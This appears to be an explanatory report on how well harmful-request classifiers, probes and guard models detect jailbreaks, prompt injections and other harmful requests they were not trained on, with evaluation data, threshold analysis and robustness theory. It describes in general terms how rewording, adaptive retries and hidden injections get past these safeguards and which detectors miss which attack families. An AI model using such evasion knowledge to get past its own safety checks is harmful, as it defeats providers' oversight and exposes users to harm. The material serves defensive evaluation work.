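# How well classifiers of different types detect harmful requests they were not trained on

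## What a harmful-request classifier does, and what counts as an unseen request

A harmful-request classifier is a program that reads what a user asks of an AI system and estimates whether the provider forbids it. Providers typically forbid requests for help with weapons, breaking into computers or harassing someone. They run classifiers alongside their language models because models trained to refuse such requests sometimes comply. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

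Developers build most of these classifiers by collecting requests labeled harmful or harmless and using a learning procedure to fit a rule that reproduces the labels. The rule must then classify requests that were not in the collection. These include many of the requests a provider most wants to stop, since people who seriously intend harm have reason to ask in ways the examples do not cover. How well the rule classifies unseen requests depends partly on the examples and partly on the type of rule.

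### From text to a decision

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), describes the usual arrangement, in which a classifier returns either "allow" or "block". After a block, the user receives a stock refusal instead of the model's answer. The classifier may read the request before the model does, the model's internal states while it works, or the reply. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the classifier allows the exchange and the model complies, so an attack can fail even when the classifier misses it.

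The classifier first turns the text into numbers called features. The simplest features are word counts. Another kind is an embedding, a vector that a separate text model produces so that texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Features can also be activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes the text. A small classifier that uses activations is called an activation probe. Researchers sometimes pass activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that converts them into many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that people can interpret each one. A decision rule then combines the features into a single score, which is compared with a threshold to determine the action.

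Besides passing or blocking a request, a system can escalate it to another classifier or send it to a different model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic in which a probe that needs little computation scores every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month's trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system refused 0.05%. A first stage that only escalates can use a loose threshold, because a wrong flag adds some computation but the user never notices. Anthropic also switches some flagged requests to a less capable model. Fortune (2026) reported in June that flagged requests about frontier model development would pass from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and that users would be able to see the switch.

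### Features and model class are separate choices

A model class is the family of decision rules from which a developer picks. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. A nearest-neighbour vote gives a request the majority label of its k closest labelled examples, while a similarity filter flags a request that is close enough to any stored harmful example. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many short chains of yes-or-no tests on single features. A kernel method scores a request by a weighted sum of its similarities to training examples. A small neural network passes the features through a few layers of adjustable sums with a simple non-linear step between them, so the boundary between harmful and harmless requests can be curved. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label requests or replies as allowed or forbidden. A prompted classifier is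 a general language model that is asked in its prompt whether a request is harmful, with no training for the task.

A classifier's features and its model class, the rule applied to those features, are separate choices, though people often conflate them. The term "embedding classifier", for example, names only the features. Any rule that takes numbers as input can use any of these features. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) compares seven classifiers trained on embeddings, of which a tree ensemble performed best. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) applies a six-layer neural network to the activations of Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, where many others would use a linear probe. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists published systems that use nearest neighbours, random forests, boosted trees and small networks. Guard models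 take in raw text, but their last step also applies a simple rule to activations, which fine-tuning has reshaped to suit that rule.

If two classifiers differ in both their features and their decision rule, comparing their scores can't show which difference made one better. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested classifiers on whole datasets kept out of training. On Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression (a linear model) scored 0.912 on raw activations and 0.838 on SAE features, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A small neural network scored 0.841. Changing the features therefore lowered the score about as much as changing the rule. On Gemma-3-27B, however, SAE features did better than raw activations, with 76.2% accuracy versus 68.3%.

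### Measuring the errors

An example with nine requests is enough to define the usual measures. Suppose a classifier scores four harmful requests at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones at 0.7, 0.55, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the harmful requests and two of the harmless ones.

- The true positive rate, also called recall or detection rate, is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags: 3 of 4, or 75%.
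- The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags: 2 of 5, or 40%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, twice their product divided by their sum: here 0.67.
- AUC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Of the 20 possible pairs, 16 are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.80.

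Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes both false flags and lowers the true positive rate to 50%. The AUC stays at 0.80 because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Precision differs from the two rates in that it also depends on how common harmful requests are. If π is the share of harmful requests in the traffic, then

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take one million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier that detects 80% of those. It catches 80. With a false positive rate of 1% it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

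| False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 80 | about 1,000 | 7.4% | 0.14 |
| 0.05% | 80 | about 500 | 14% | 0.24 |
| 0.01% | 80 | about 100 | 44% | 0.57 |

In the top row, catching all 100 harmful requests would raise precision only from 0.8% to 1.0%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. A base rate of 100 in a million is plausible. OpenAI has estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, which is the same rate, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and said that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. Those messages are not misuse, but the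 same calculation applies to a classifier that looks for them.

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful requests than this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of a related kind of detector, which looks for AI agents acting on instructions an attacker has planted in text they read. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. The classifier in the top row of the table would have an F1 of 0.88 on a test set that is half harmful, compared with 0.02 on the million requests.

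The false positive rate depends on which harmless requests the tester picks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to provoke mistakes, so the result doesn't estimate the false positive rate for everyday traffic, though it may be close to what a security researcher would experience.

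A classifier with low precision may still be worth running. According to *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), this depends on the drawbacks of the intervention and the harm it prevents. Ten thousand false positives do little harm if each flagged request only gets a second look, but if the requests are refused, ten thousand users are turned away for no reason.

### Four ways for a request to be unseen

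A request may differ from the training examples in its source, its type of harm, its wording, or the policy that applies to it. For example, suppose a homework helper for schools is not allowed to write pupils' essays or help with forgery. Its developers trained its classifier on messages from one school's website, nearly all of them like "Write my essay on Hamlet".

A new source appears when a second school joins, where pupils dictate to their phones. The same demand now arrives without punctuation and in the middle of a remark about the bus. The pupils aren't trying to evade the classifier, but the features may look quite different. Changes of this kind can cause misses or false alarms, and Shire and Kim found an example of each. A fine-tuned language model that was nearly perfect elsewhere caught only 43.5% of attacks set in computer code. Logistic regression on word weights kept its detection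 rate on legal text but flagged 25.2% of the harmless passages. In Fomin's tests, a probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless emails from the Enron company when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't.

It is often unclear which sources of prompts are new to a guard model, because its training data may already contain the public test prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on public benchmarks and on newly written prompts. Even the model that generalised best scored 6.5 points lower on the new prompts. The paper interprets the drops as a sign of overfitting to the benchmarks and possibly of contamination, meaning that the test prompts were in the models' training data.

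A pupil's request for an absence note written in a parent's name involves a new harm topic if the rules forbid forgery but no training example concerns it. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested how one guard model handles new topics by removing four from its training data. The model did about as well on three of them as it did with full training, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%. One plausible reason is that requests to reproduce a protected text share little vocabulary or tone with requests for violence or abuse, so training on those other topics does little to help a classifier detect copyright violations.

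A request can also be unseen only in its wording, with a familiar source and topic. For example, a pupil who wants to cheat might ask for "a model answer on Hamlet, 800 words, with a few natural spelling mistakes". *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested how well probes detect reworded harmful requests. The threshold was set so that about 1% of plainly worded harmless requests were flagged. Among harmful requests that the model had failed to refuse, the best-trained probe caught 72% of those with a persuasive framing and 79% of those in a jailbreak. But rewording can also raise the scores of harmless requests, and the probe had no advantage over the model's own refusals when the researchers compared them at the same false alarm rate.

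A new policy differs from the other cases because the text of the request stays the same. If the school decides in September that outlines count as cheating, a request for an outline that was harmless in June is now forbidden, and a classifier can't detect that change from the request alone. Changing what counts as harmful can greatly affect measured performance. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested Qwen Guard, an Alibaba model that sorts text into safe, unsafe and "controversial". The same outputs gave 84.0% recall and 68.8% precision when controversial texts were treated as unsafe, but 46.8% recall and 89.1% precision when they were treated as safe.

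In practice the four kinds overlap. A held-out dataset usually differs from the training data in its authors, mix of topics and style, and sometimes in its definition of harm, so a poor result alone is not enough to identify which kind of novelty caused it.

### Ordinary shift and deliberate evasion

Distribution shift is any difference, intended or not, between the requests a classifier was trained on and those it receives in use. Evasion is the narrower case in which an adversary changes a request in response to the classifier's output while keeping its harmful aim. A jailbreak copied from an old forum post is a distribution shift for a classifier that was not trained on it, even though its author wrote it to deceive a different system. It becomes evasion when someone sees this classifier block the prompt and changes the prompt in response.

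Under ordinary distribution shift, a detection rate of 80% means that a fifth of harmful requests get through. The same rate gives much less protection against someone who can try again. If each new version of a request had an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes would be 89%. Real attempts are not independent. Ten variations on one idea may all fail, while an adversary who learns from each refusal may need fewer than ten attempts. The result therefore depends on how many attempts the adversary can make and how much they learn from each one.

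Most published tests leave out attackers who adapt. The attacker in Shire and Kim's benchmark uses a fixed set of strategies and receives no feedback, and only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included adaptive attackers. Fomin says that a good score on held-out datasets is not evidence of adversarial robustness, and cites 2025 work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. The system in the first *Constitutional Classifiers* paper (2025) held up against a varied set of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, including strategies it had not seen. That is reassuring about unfamiliar strategies, but an automated test with a fixed set of attempts cannot show what an attacker would try next.

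Testing whether a classifier can be evaded means paying people to try, so the result measures how much effort evasion takes. Cunningham and colleagues recorded roughly 198,000 attempts against their final system over an estimated 1,736 hours, which turned up one high-risk vulnerability. These figures apply only to the people who took part. In the same kind of bounty programme for an earlier version, no one found a jailbreak that worked on every target question, but experts outside the programme later found some using automated tools and considerable effort.

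Because the effort an attack takes matters, a provider can also defend itself by making attempts expensive. Anthropic charges for certain requests that its classifiers block before any output, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It does this only for biology, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and frontier model development, the categories where it reports its lowest false positive rates. If precision were as low as in the top row of the table, nearly everyone charged for a refusal would have asked for something harmless.

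## How detection of unseen requests is measured

Developers usually test a classifier by setting aside a random part of their labelled requests, training it on the rest and then testing it on the part they set aside. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into fifths and repeat this process five times, setting aside a different fifth each time. The classifier has not been trained on the test requests, but nearly all of them come from datasets that also supplied many of its training examples, with the same authors, formatting and phrasing. A random split therefore measures how well the classifier handles new requests from the sources it was trained on.

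The result is most misleading when each dataset contains only one class, as many public ones do. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 harmful requests, all one-line commands, with 1,000 harmless emails, all beginning with a subject line. Under a random split, the rule "harmless if it has a subject line" classifies every test request correctly. But it would also label a request for a forged prescription harmless if it arrived by email. The subject line is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to harm.

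Published benchmarks can be just as lopsided. In the one that Harsh and colleagues assembled, all 35,938 harmless samples come from a single dataset, and the other three datasets contain only harmful samples. They tested ready-made guard models without training them on this data, so no model could learn from it to link source with harmfulness, but the false positive rates were still measured on only one source. Recall also depended heavily on the source. Qwen Guard caught all 103 prompts from HarmBench, a list of harmful requests, but only 55% of the 154 from StrongREJECT, a similar list where four other guard models caught everything. Those two lists make up 0.6% of the harmful samples, so a failure on either hardly changes the overall score.

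### Leaving out a dataset or a category

Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) keeps the classifier from learning anything about the source it will face:

1. Remove every request in one dataset from the training data.
2. Train the classifier from scratch on the other datasets.
3. Score the removed dataset.
4. Put that dataset back, remove the next one, and continue until each has served as the test set.

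With 17 datasets, this takes 17 training runs. Each run takes minutes for logistic regression, but fine-tuning a large model that many times can take too much compute to be practical.

A dataset with only one class has no AUC, because there are no pairs of harmful and harmless requests to compare. Testers report accuracy instead, which equals the true positive rate on an all-harmful dataset and one minus the false positive rate on an all-harmless one. Fomin pooled the scores from all the runs to get a single AUC. Each run produces a different classifier, and the classifiers' scores may not be on the same scale, so the pooled AUC can be low even if each classifier ranks requests well within its own test set.

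Leave-one-category-out testing removes all the datasets of one kind, such as everything labelled as a jailbreak, from the training data together. This is a harder test than removing one dataset at a time when the datasets in a category resemble each other, as AdvBench and HarmBench do. Both are lists of directly worded harmful requests. A linear probe detected about 71% of their requests when Fomin removed them one at a time, but 45% when he removed both. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in documents, the same change lowered detection by one point or less. Detection of one collection of email attacks rose by 9.9 points when he also removed the other injection datasets. A detection rate for "unseen" requests is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what stayed in the training data.

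Overlap between datasets can also make LODO too lenient. Fomin's audit found a 10.5% rate of exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts, so the classifiers were tested on some harmless prompts that were also in their training data. He expects removing the duplicates to lower the LODO results relative to cross-validation.

Splitting the sources once, into some for training and others for testing, takes less computation. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trains jailbreak detectors on four sources and tests them on five others. Its test set is 97% jailbreaks, so a program that flagged every prompt would be 97% accurate, and any false positive rate would be based on only the 100 or so prompts that aren't jailbreaks.

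### What theory can promise

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from one kind of data to another. They call the data it learned from the source domain and the data it meets later the target domain. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, the bound for a classifier h is

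error on target ≤ error on source + ½d + λ.

Here λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single rule in the model class could achieve. The divergence d measures how different the two domains are in ways that rules in the class can detect. Any two rules in the class disagree on some fraction of source requests and some fraction of target requests, and d is twice the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of rules.

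Disagreement matters because the proof compares h with the ideal rule, which is the rule that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where the ideal rule is wrong or where the two disagree. If both have low error on the source, they seldom disagree there, and ½d limits how much more often they can disagree on the target.

Unlabeled texts are enough to estimate a divergence of this kind. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source texts from target texts, add its error rates on the two, subtract the sum from one and double the result. If the best linear classifier mistakes 5% of each for the other, this gives 2 × (1 − 0.10) = 1.8. For linear rules with an adjustable threshold, d is at least that large. Half of 1.8 is 0.9, so the bound would allow the error to rise from 1% on the source to 91% on the target, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. *From Approximation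 to Emergence* (2026) also notes that the bound is loose whenever a classifier can easily tell the domains apart.

The λ term covers a change of policy, such as the school's ban on outlines, because no single rule can satisfy both the old policy and the new one, however similar the requests look. Some requests have no settled label even within one policy. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) sets out to bound error in these cases by giving each input a probability for each label.

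No method that learns only from source data can do well on every target problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that two target problems can be indistinguishable in the source data but require different answers, so a learner that does well on one must fail on the other. One recent approach also gives the learner unlabelled target data, and allows it to output no classifier if it can't certify that one will perform well. This could suit AI service providers, which have plenty of unlabelled traffic.

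A large divergence permits failure but does not make it certain. How much detection actually falls is something researchers have to measure.

### How far detection falls on a new dataset

The fullest measurement so far is Fomin's, which uses a benchmark of 18 datasets and about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The samples include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions planted in emails or tool outputs, attempts to extract a secret password, and ordinary questions and emails. Fomin merged one small dataset into a similar one, which left 17 for leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. Six of these were all malicious, five were all harmless and six were mixed. The main classifier was logistic regression on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message.

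| Language model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama, the share of malicious-harmless pairs that the classifier put in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The official test sets that came with six of the datasets didn't expose this problem. The AUC on them was 0.997, because the test prompts had the same sources as the training prompts. A partial run on Llama-3.3-70B, a model almost nine times larger, gave a LODO AUC of 0.910, which was no improvement. Fomin picked layers partly by their LODO accuracy, so some of the held-out figures are probably slightly too high.

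The gap also appears on datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, so the all-malicious and all-harmless datasets do not cause the whole gap. It averaged 12.5 points across five mixed datasets, excluding a sixth that is 95% malicious. Among datasets with official test sets, the largest drop was on Jayavibhav, which contains equal parts jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Accuracy there fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. On SafeGuard, also mixed, it fell by only 1.2 points.

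The results are very uneven and seem hard to predict. With Llama's activations, the probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs, while the same kind of probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Reading the activations four tokens later raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but cut it from 71% to 29% on LLMail, a set of email attacks. The average accuracy of about 82% is therefore a poor guide to how such a probe would do on the next new source.

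### Shortcuts, and attempts to remove them

Fomin tested whether activations reveal a prompt's source by training a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets the prompt came from. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time using SAE features and 89.1% using raw activations, compared with 5.6% for a baseline guess. The activations therefore contain the information a classifier would need to rely on a prompt's source.

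To find out which features the harm classifier uses as shortcuts, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after removing each dataset in turn. A feature's retention is the lowest ratio of its weight after a removal to its weight in the full classifier. For example, if a feature's weight is 2.0 in the full classifier, 0.1 without the password attacks, and about 1.9 without any other dataset, its retention is 0.05, so nearly all its importance depended on the password attacks. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, which made shortcuts of 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted SAE features on Llama and 22 of 50 on Gemma. These counts depend heavily on the cut-off, since the share on Llama rises from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7.

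Removing the 14 shortcuts barely changed the mean AUC on mixed datasets, which fell from 0.867 to 0.866, though one dataset gained 2.8 points and another lost 2.4. Other features apparently carried the same information. Fomin concludes that retention helps diagnose a classifier but does not show that these features cause the gap.

He also tried seven established methods for making a classifier less dependent on its sources. None came close to closing the gap.

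| Method | Change in LODO result (points) |
|---|---|
| Train features that conceal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in activation space that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give examples from small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features on Gemma to zero | +0.7 |

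The second row is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the 16 that identify datasets must also carry information about harm. Without those 16, detection of the LLMail attacks rose by 21.4 points and detection of InjecAgent fell by 34.4. Fomin reads this as partial overlap between the features that identify a dataset and those that identify an attack. Some overlap is unavoidable with his data because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class. Any feature that truly indicates harm therefore also helps to identify the dataset, and removing it worsens detection. A benchmark in which every source supplied both harmful and harmless requests would make the two kinds of information easier to separate.

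### Comparing decision rules and products

On the same tests, using Llama's activations, the small neural network and the SAE features both scored about seven points below the linear probe in pooled AUC. The network was closer in accuracy, with 80.1% against the linear probe's 81.8%, while the SAE features scored 74.5%. Differences in the scale of output scores between the 17 separately trained networks may partly explain the network's larger gap in AUC.

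Most of the SAE features' deficit comes from one dataset, BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables. It supplies 15,000 of the samples, and the SAE version classified 26.1% of them correctly, compared with 63.1% for raw activations. Without BIPIA, accuracy comes to 82.6% for SAE features and 84.9% for raw activations. Since the SAE features did better on Gemma, these results don't support a general ranking of either features or rules.

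Fomin also tested a rule with no trained weights, which assigns a request to the class whose average is closer, after allowing for how the activations vary. The rule was 76.0% accurate. It matched or beat logistic regression on several direct attacks and raised fewer false alarms on Enron emails, but it caught 34.0% of LLMail, compared with 71.4% for logistic regression.

His comparison with existing products is most useful where the false positive rates match. Meta's PromptGuard 2 detects attempts to override a model's instructions, and its Llama Guard 3 detects harmful content. The judge is Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to label each text.

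| Detector | False positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Hidden injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Linear probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Prompted judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
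| Linear probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

Each detector does best on roughly what its developers built it for. Llama Guard is by far the best at detecting direct harmful requests but is weak on everything else. Fomin lists as a contribution that the probe beats all three baselines on hidden injections at matched rates, but it trails by 17 points at PromptGuard's strict setting. PromptGuard's perfect score on password extraction may overstate its ability, because every prompt in that category contains the same system message about a secret password, and a detector that reacts to the message would catch them all.

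The comparison is also uneven. Fomin retrained his own probe without each test dataset, but he could not do the same for the products. Their developers may have trained on some of these public datasets, which would give the products an advantage that the probe does not have under LODO. Where a product does worse than the probe, however, the prompts may belong to a kind of attack its developers never meant it to handle.

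Two other published detectors of prompt injection performed very differently on the same data. ProtectAI's flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts and none of the direct harmful requests. Deepset's caught 99.8% of the harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts. The prompted judge's results varied almost as much with the wording of its instructions, so testing a single wording would have revealed little about it. Across four wordings, it detected from 11% to 93% of hidden injections, and the wording that reached 93% flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

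### Thresholds that do not carry over

AUC and LODO accuracy do not measure whether a provider could choose a workable threshold in advance. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets, so a provider who had never seen a dataset could not have known which threshold to use for it.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that read a language model's internal signals. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts typed by real users. A detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the language model. A linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 19.8%, about four times the intended rate. The rates apparently rose because real users write differently from the curated prompts used to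 set the thresholds.

Setting the threshold on real traffic brought false alarms closer to the budget, but it also exposed attack families that the detectors mostly missed despite a high AUC. For example, suppose 2% of harmless requests score above every request in some attack family, and the other 98% score below all of them. The AUC for that family is 0.98. But a provider that tolerates false alarms on only 1% of harmless requests must set the threshold within that top 2%, above the whole family, so it detects none of the attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting detection for each attack family at a stated low false positive rate, measured on traffic like the deployed system's.

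They also found that a large test set can contain very little variety. The prompts published for one attack family all made the same request and differed mainly in the text appended to it. A high score on hundreds of those prompts is weak evidence that a classifier can detect other requests, so the researchers built a replacement set of 850 different requests.

### New prompts and contamination

LODO works only if the tester can retrain the classifier. For a finished guard model, which may have been trained on the public test prompts, the nearest substitute is to write new prompts. Richard Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.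 Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

Young wrote the new prompts for the study and acknowledges that they may be biased towards attack styles expected to succeed. Just over half present the request as academic research or company business. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 (93%) are harmful, compared with about 62% of the public prompts. This difference lowers the accuracy of any model that tends to label prompts "safe", even if it detects the same share of harmful prompts in both sets.

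The two effects can be separated using the paper's totals. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from its accuracy figures, and the ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
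| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is real, as the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from nine in ten to about one in three. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, despite an apparent drop of 26 points. A small gap between the sets does not show that a model performs well. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which the paper calls the best generaliser, caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly rejected about a third of harmless prompts.

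Contamination is one possible reason for Qwen3Guard's drop, but Young says his study can't prove it. The new prompts are also harder. On those framed as company business, even the best of the ten models was right only a quarter of the time, and models that did badly on the public prompts failed too, which memorising test prompts would not explain. Some labels are also debatable. One prompt in the borderline category asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and Young counts nearly every error in that category as a harmful prompt let through. Another new prompt comes from a bereaved customer who wants a late refund. A guard model trained to detect violence and crime could reasonably pass both, so part of the drop may reflect a change in what counts as harmful.

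Testing for contamination would require new prompts that match the public ones in difficulty and labelling. A researcher could, for instance, ask the people who wrote a public benchmark to write a second set using their original instructions, then compare the scores on the two sets. A lower score on the second set would then be much clearer evidence of contamination. Researchers can also generate new prompts from written policies, as *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did for eight fields including finance and law, but this changes the policy as well as the prompts.

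Some of the errors in Young's study are also unrelated to recognising harm. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B answered the prompt instead of labelling it in 11.1% of cases, and Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template around the prompt. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so the smaller differences between models are not reliable.

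### What a fixed test set leaves out

None of these tests includes an adversary who adapts to the classifier, as attackers have done successfully against many published defences. A fixed test can still show that a classifier is weak. When Fomin's probe on Llama was tested on HarmBench without having been trained on it, it missed 57% of the prompts, though nobody had altered them to evade it. An adversary could do at least as well by sending the same prompts, and the test doesn't show how much better they could do by adapting.

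## What classifiers assume about similar inputs

Labelled examples determine how to label a new request only when combined with an assumption about how the request relates to them. Suppose only 20 different requests were possible and a developer had labelled six of them. There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to label the other 14, all consistent with the six labels. Any one of the 14 is labelled harmful in half of these ways and harmless in the other half, so the six labels alone give no reason to prefer either answer. Labelling more requests reduces the number of possible ways, but each request still unlabelled is harmful in exactly half of those that remain.

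Learning procedures favor some of the rules that fit the training data over others, and most favor rules that give similar requests the same label. The features and the model class largely determine which requests count as similar.

### Similarity, smoothness and margin

Two requests count as similar if the distance between their features is small. This is usually the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature.

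Smoothness concerns how fast the classifier's score changes. Let f(x) be the score of a request with features x, and suppose the classifier flags the request when f(x) is above zero. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

holds for every pair x and x′, where d is the distance between them. If L is small, similar requests must have similar scores.

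The word "margin" has two meanings, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, keeps apart. An input margin is the distance from a request to the nearest point with a different label. A class margin is the gap between the score of the winning class and that of the runner-up, which for a single score with a threshold at zero is just |f(x)|. Only the class margin is easy to read off, but L links it to the input margin. Suppose the classifier flags x but not x′. The score has then dropped by at least f(x) between the two. It can't drop by more than L × d(x, x′), so d(x, x′) must be at least f(x)/L. The same argument works for a request that the classifier passes. No decision can therefore flip within a distance of

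|f(x)| / L,

which is the safe radius of x. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call such a radius a certificate. If L is known, one run of the classifier is enough to compute it. It covers every alteration within the radius, including those nobody has tried.

A high score alone doesn't imply a large radius, because multiplying every score by ten also multiplies L by ten without changing any decision. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard image classifier had a class margin of 10.2 on a photograph, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

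For ordinary neural networks, L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the layers usually gives an upper limit that is far too high, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. Setting L too low is worse, because it makes the radius too large and the guarantee false. Brau and colleagues describe a published program with flaws of this general kind. It reported a model as certified on 98.42% of test images, although many altered images within the certified distance fooled the model.

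Even a sound certificate shows only that a decision is stable. If a classifier confidently passes a harmful request, the certificate means that it also passes nearby inputs.

### Six examples and three rules

A small example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Let x₁ measure harmful-topic cues in a request and x₂ measure harmless-context cues, such as a mention of a class or a novel. Both features can take fractional values. The harmful examples are (3, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 1), and the harmless ones are (0, 3), (1, 3) and (1, 4). The three rules below all classify these six examples correctly, but each misses a different new harmful request that the other two catch.

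| Rule | Flags a request if | Safe radius at (3, 1) | Harmful newcomer it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x₁ − x₂ is above 0 | 1.41 | (2.4, 2.6) |
| Similarity filter | it is within distance 2 of a harmful example | 2 | (8, 6) |
| One-split tree | x₁ is above 2 | 1 | (1.9, 0) |

The linear rule's score at (3, 1) is 3 − 1 = 2. The score changes fastest when x₁ falls and x₂ rises by the same amount. A step of length 1 in that direction changes each feature by 0.71 and the score by 1.41, so L is 1.41 and the safe radius is 2/1.41 = 1.41. The filter's score is 2 minus the distance to the nearest harmful example. Moving a request a given distance changes its distance to any example by at most that much, so L is 1 and the safe radius at (3, 1) is 2. The tree's verdict changes abruptly at the split, but its safe radius is simply the distance from (3, 1) to the line x₁ = 2, which is 1.

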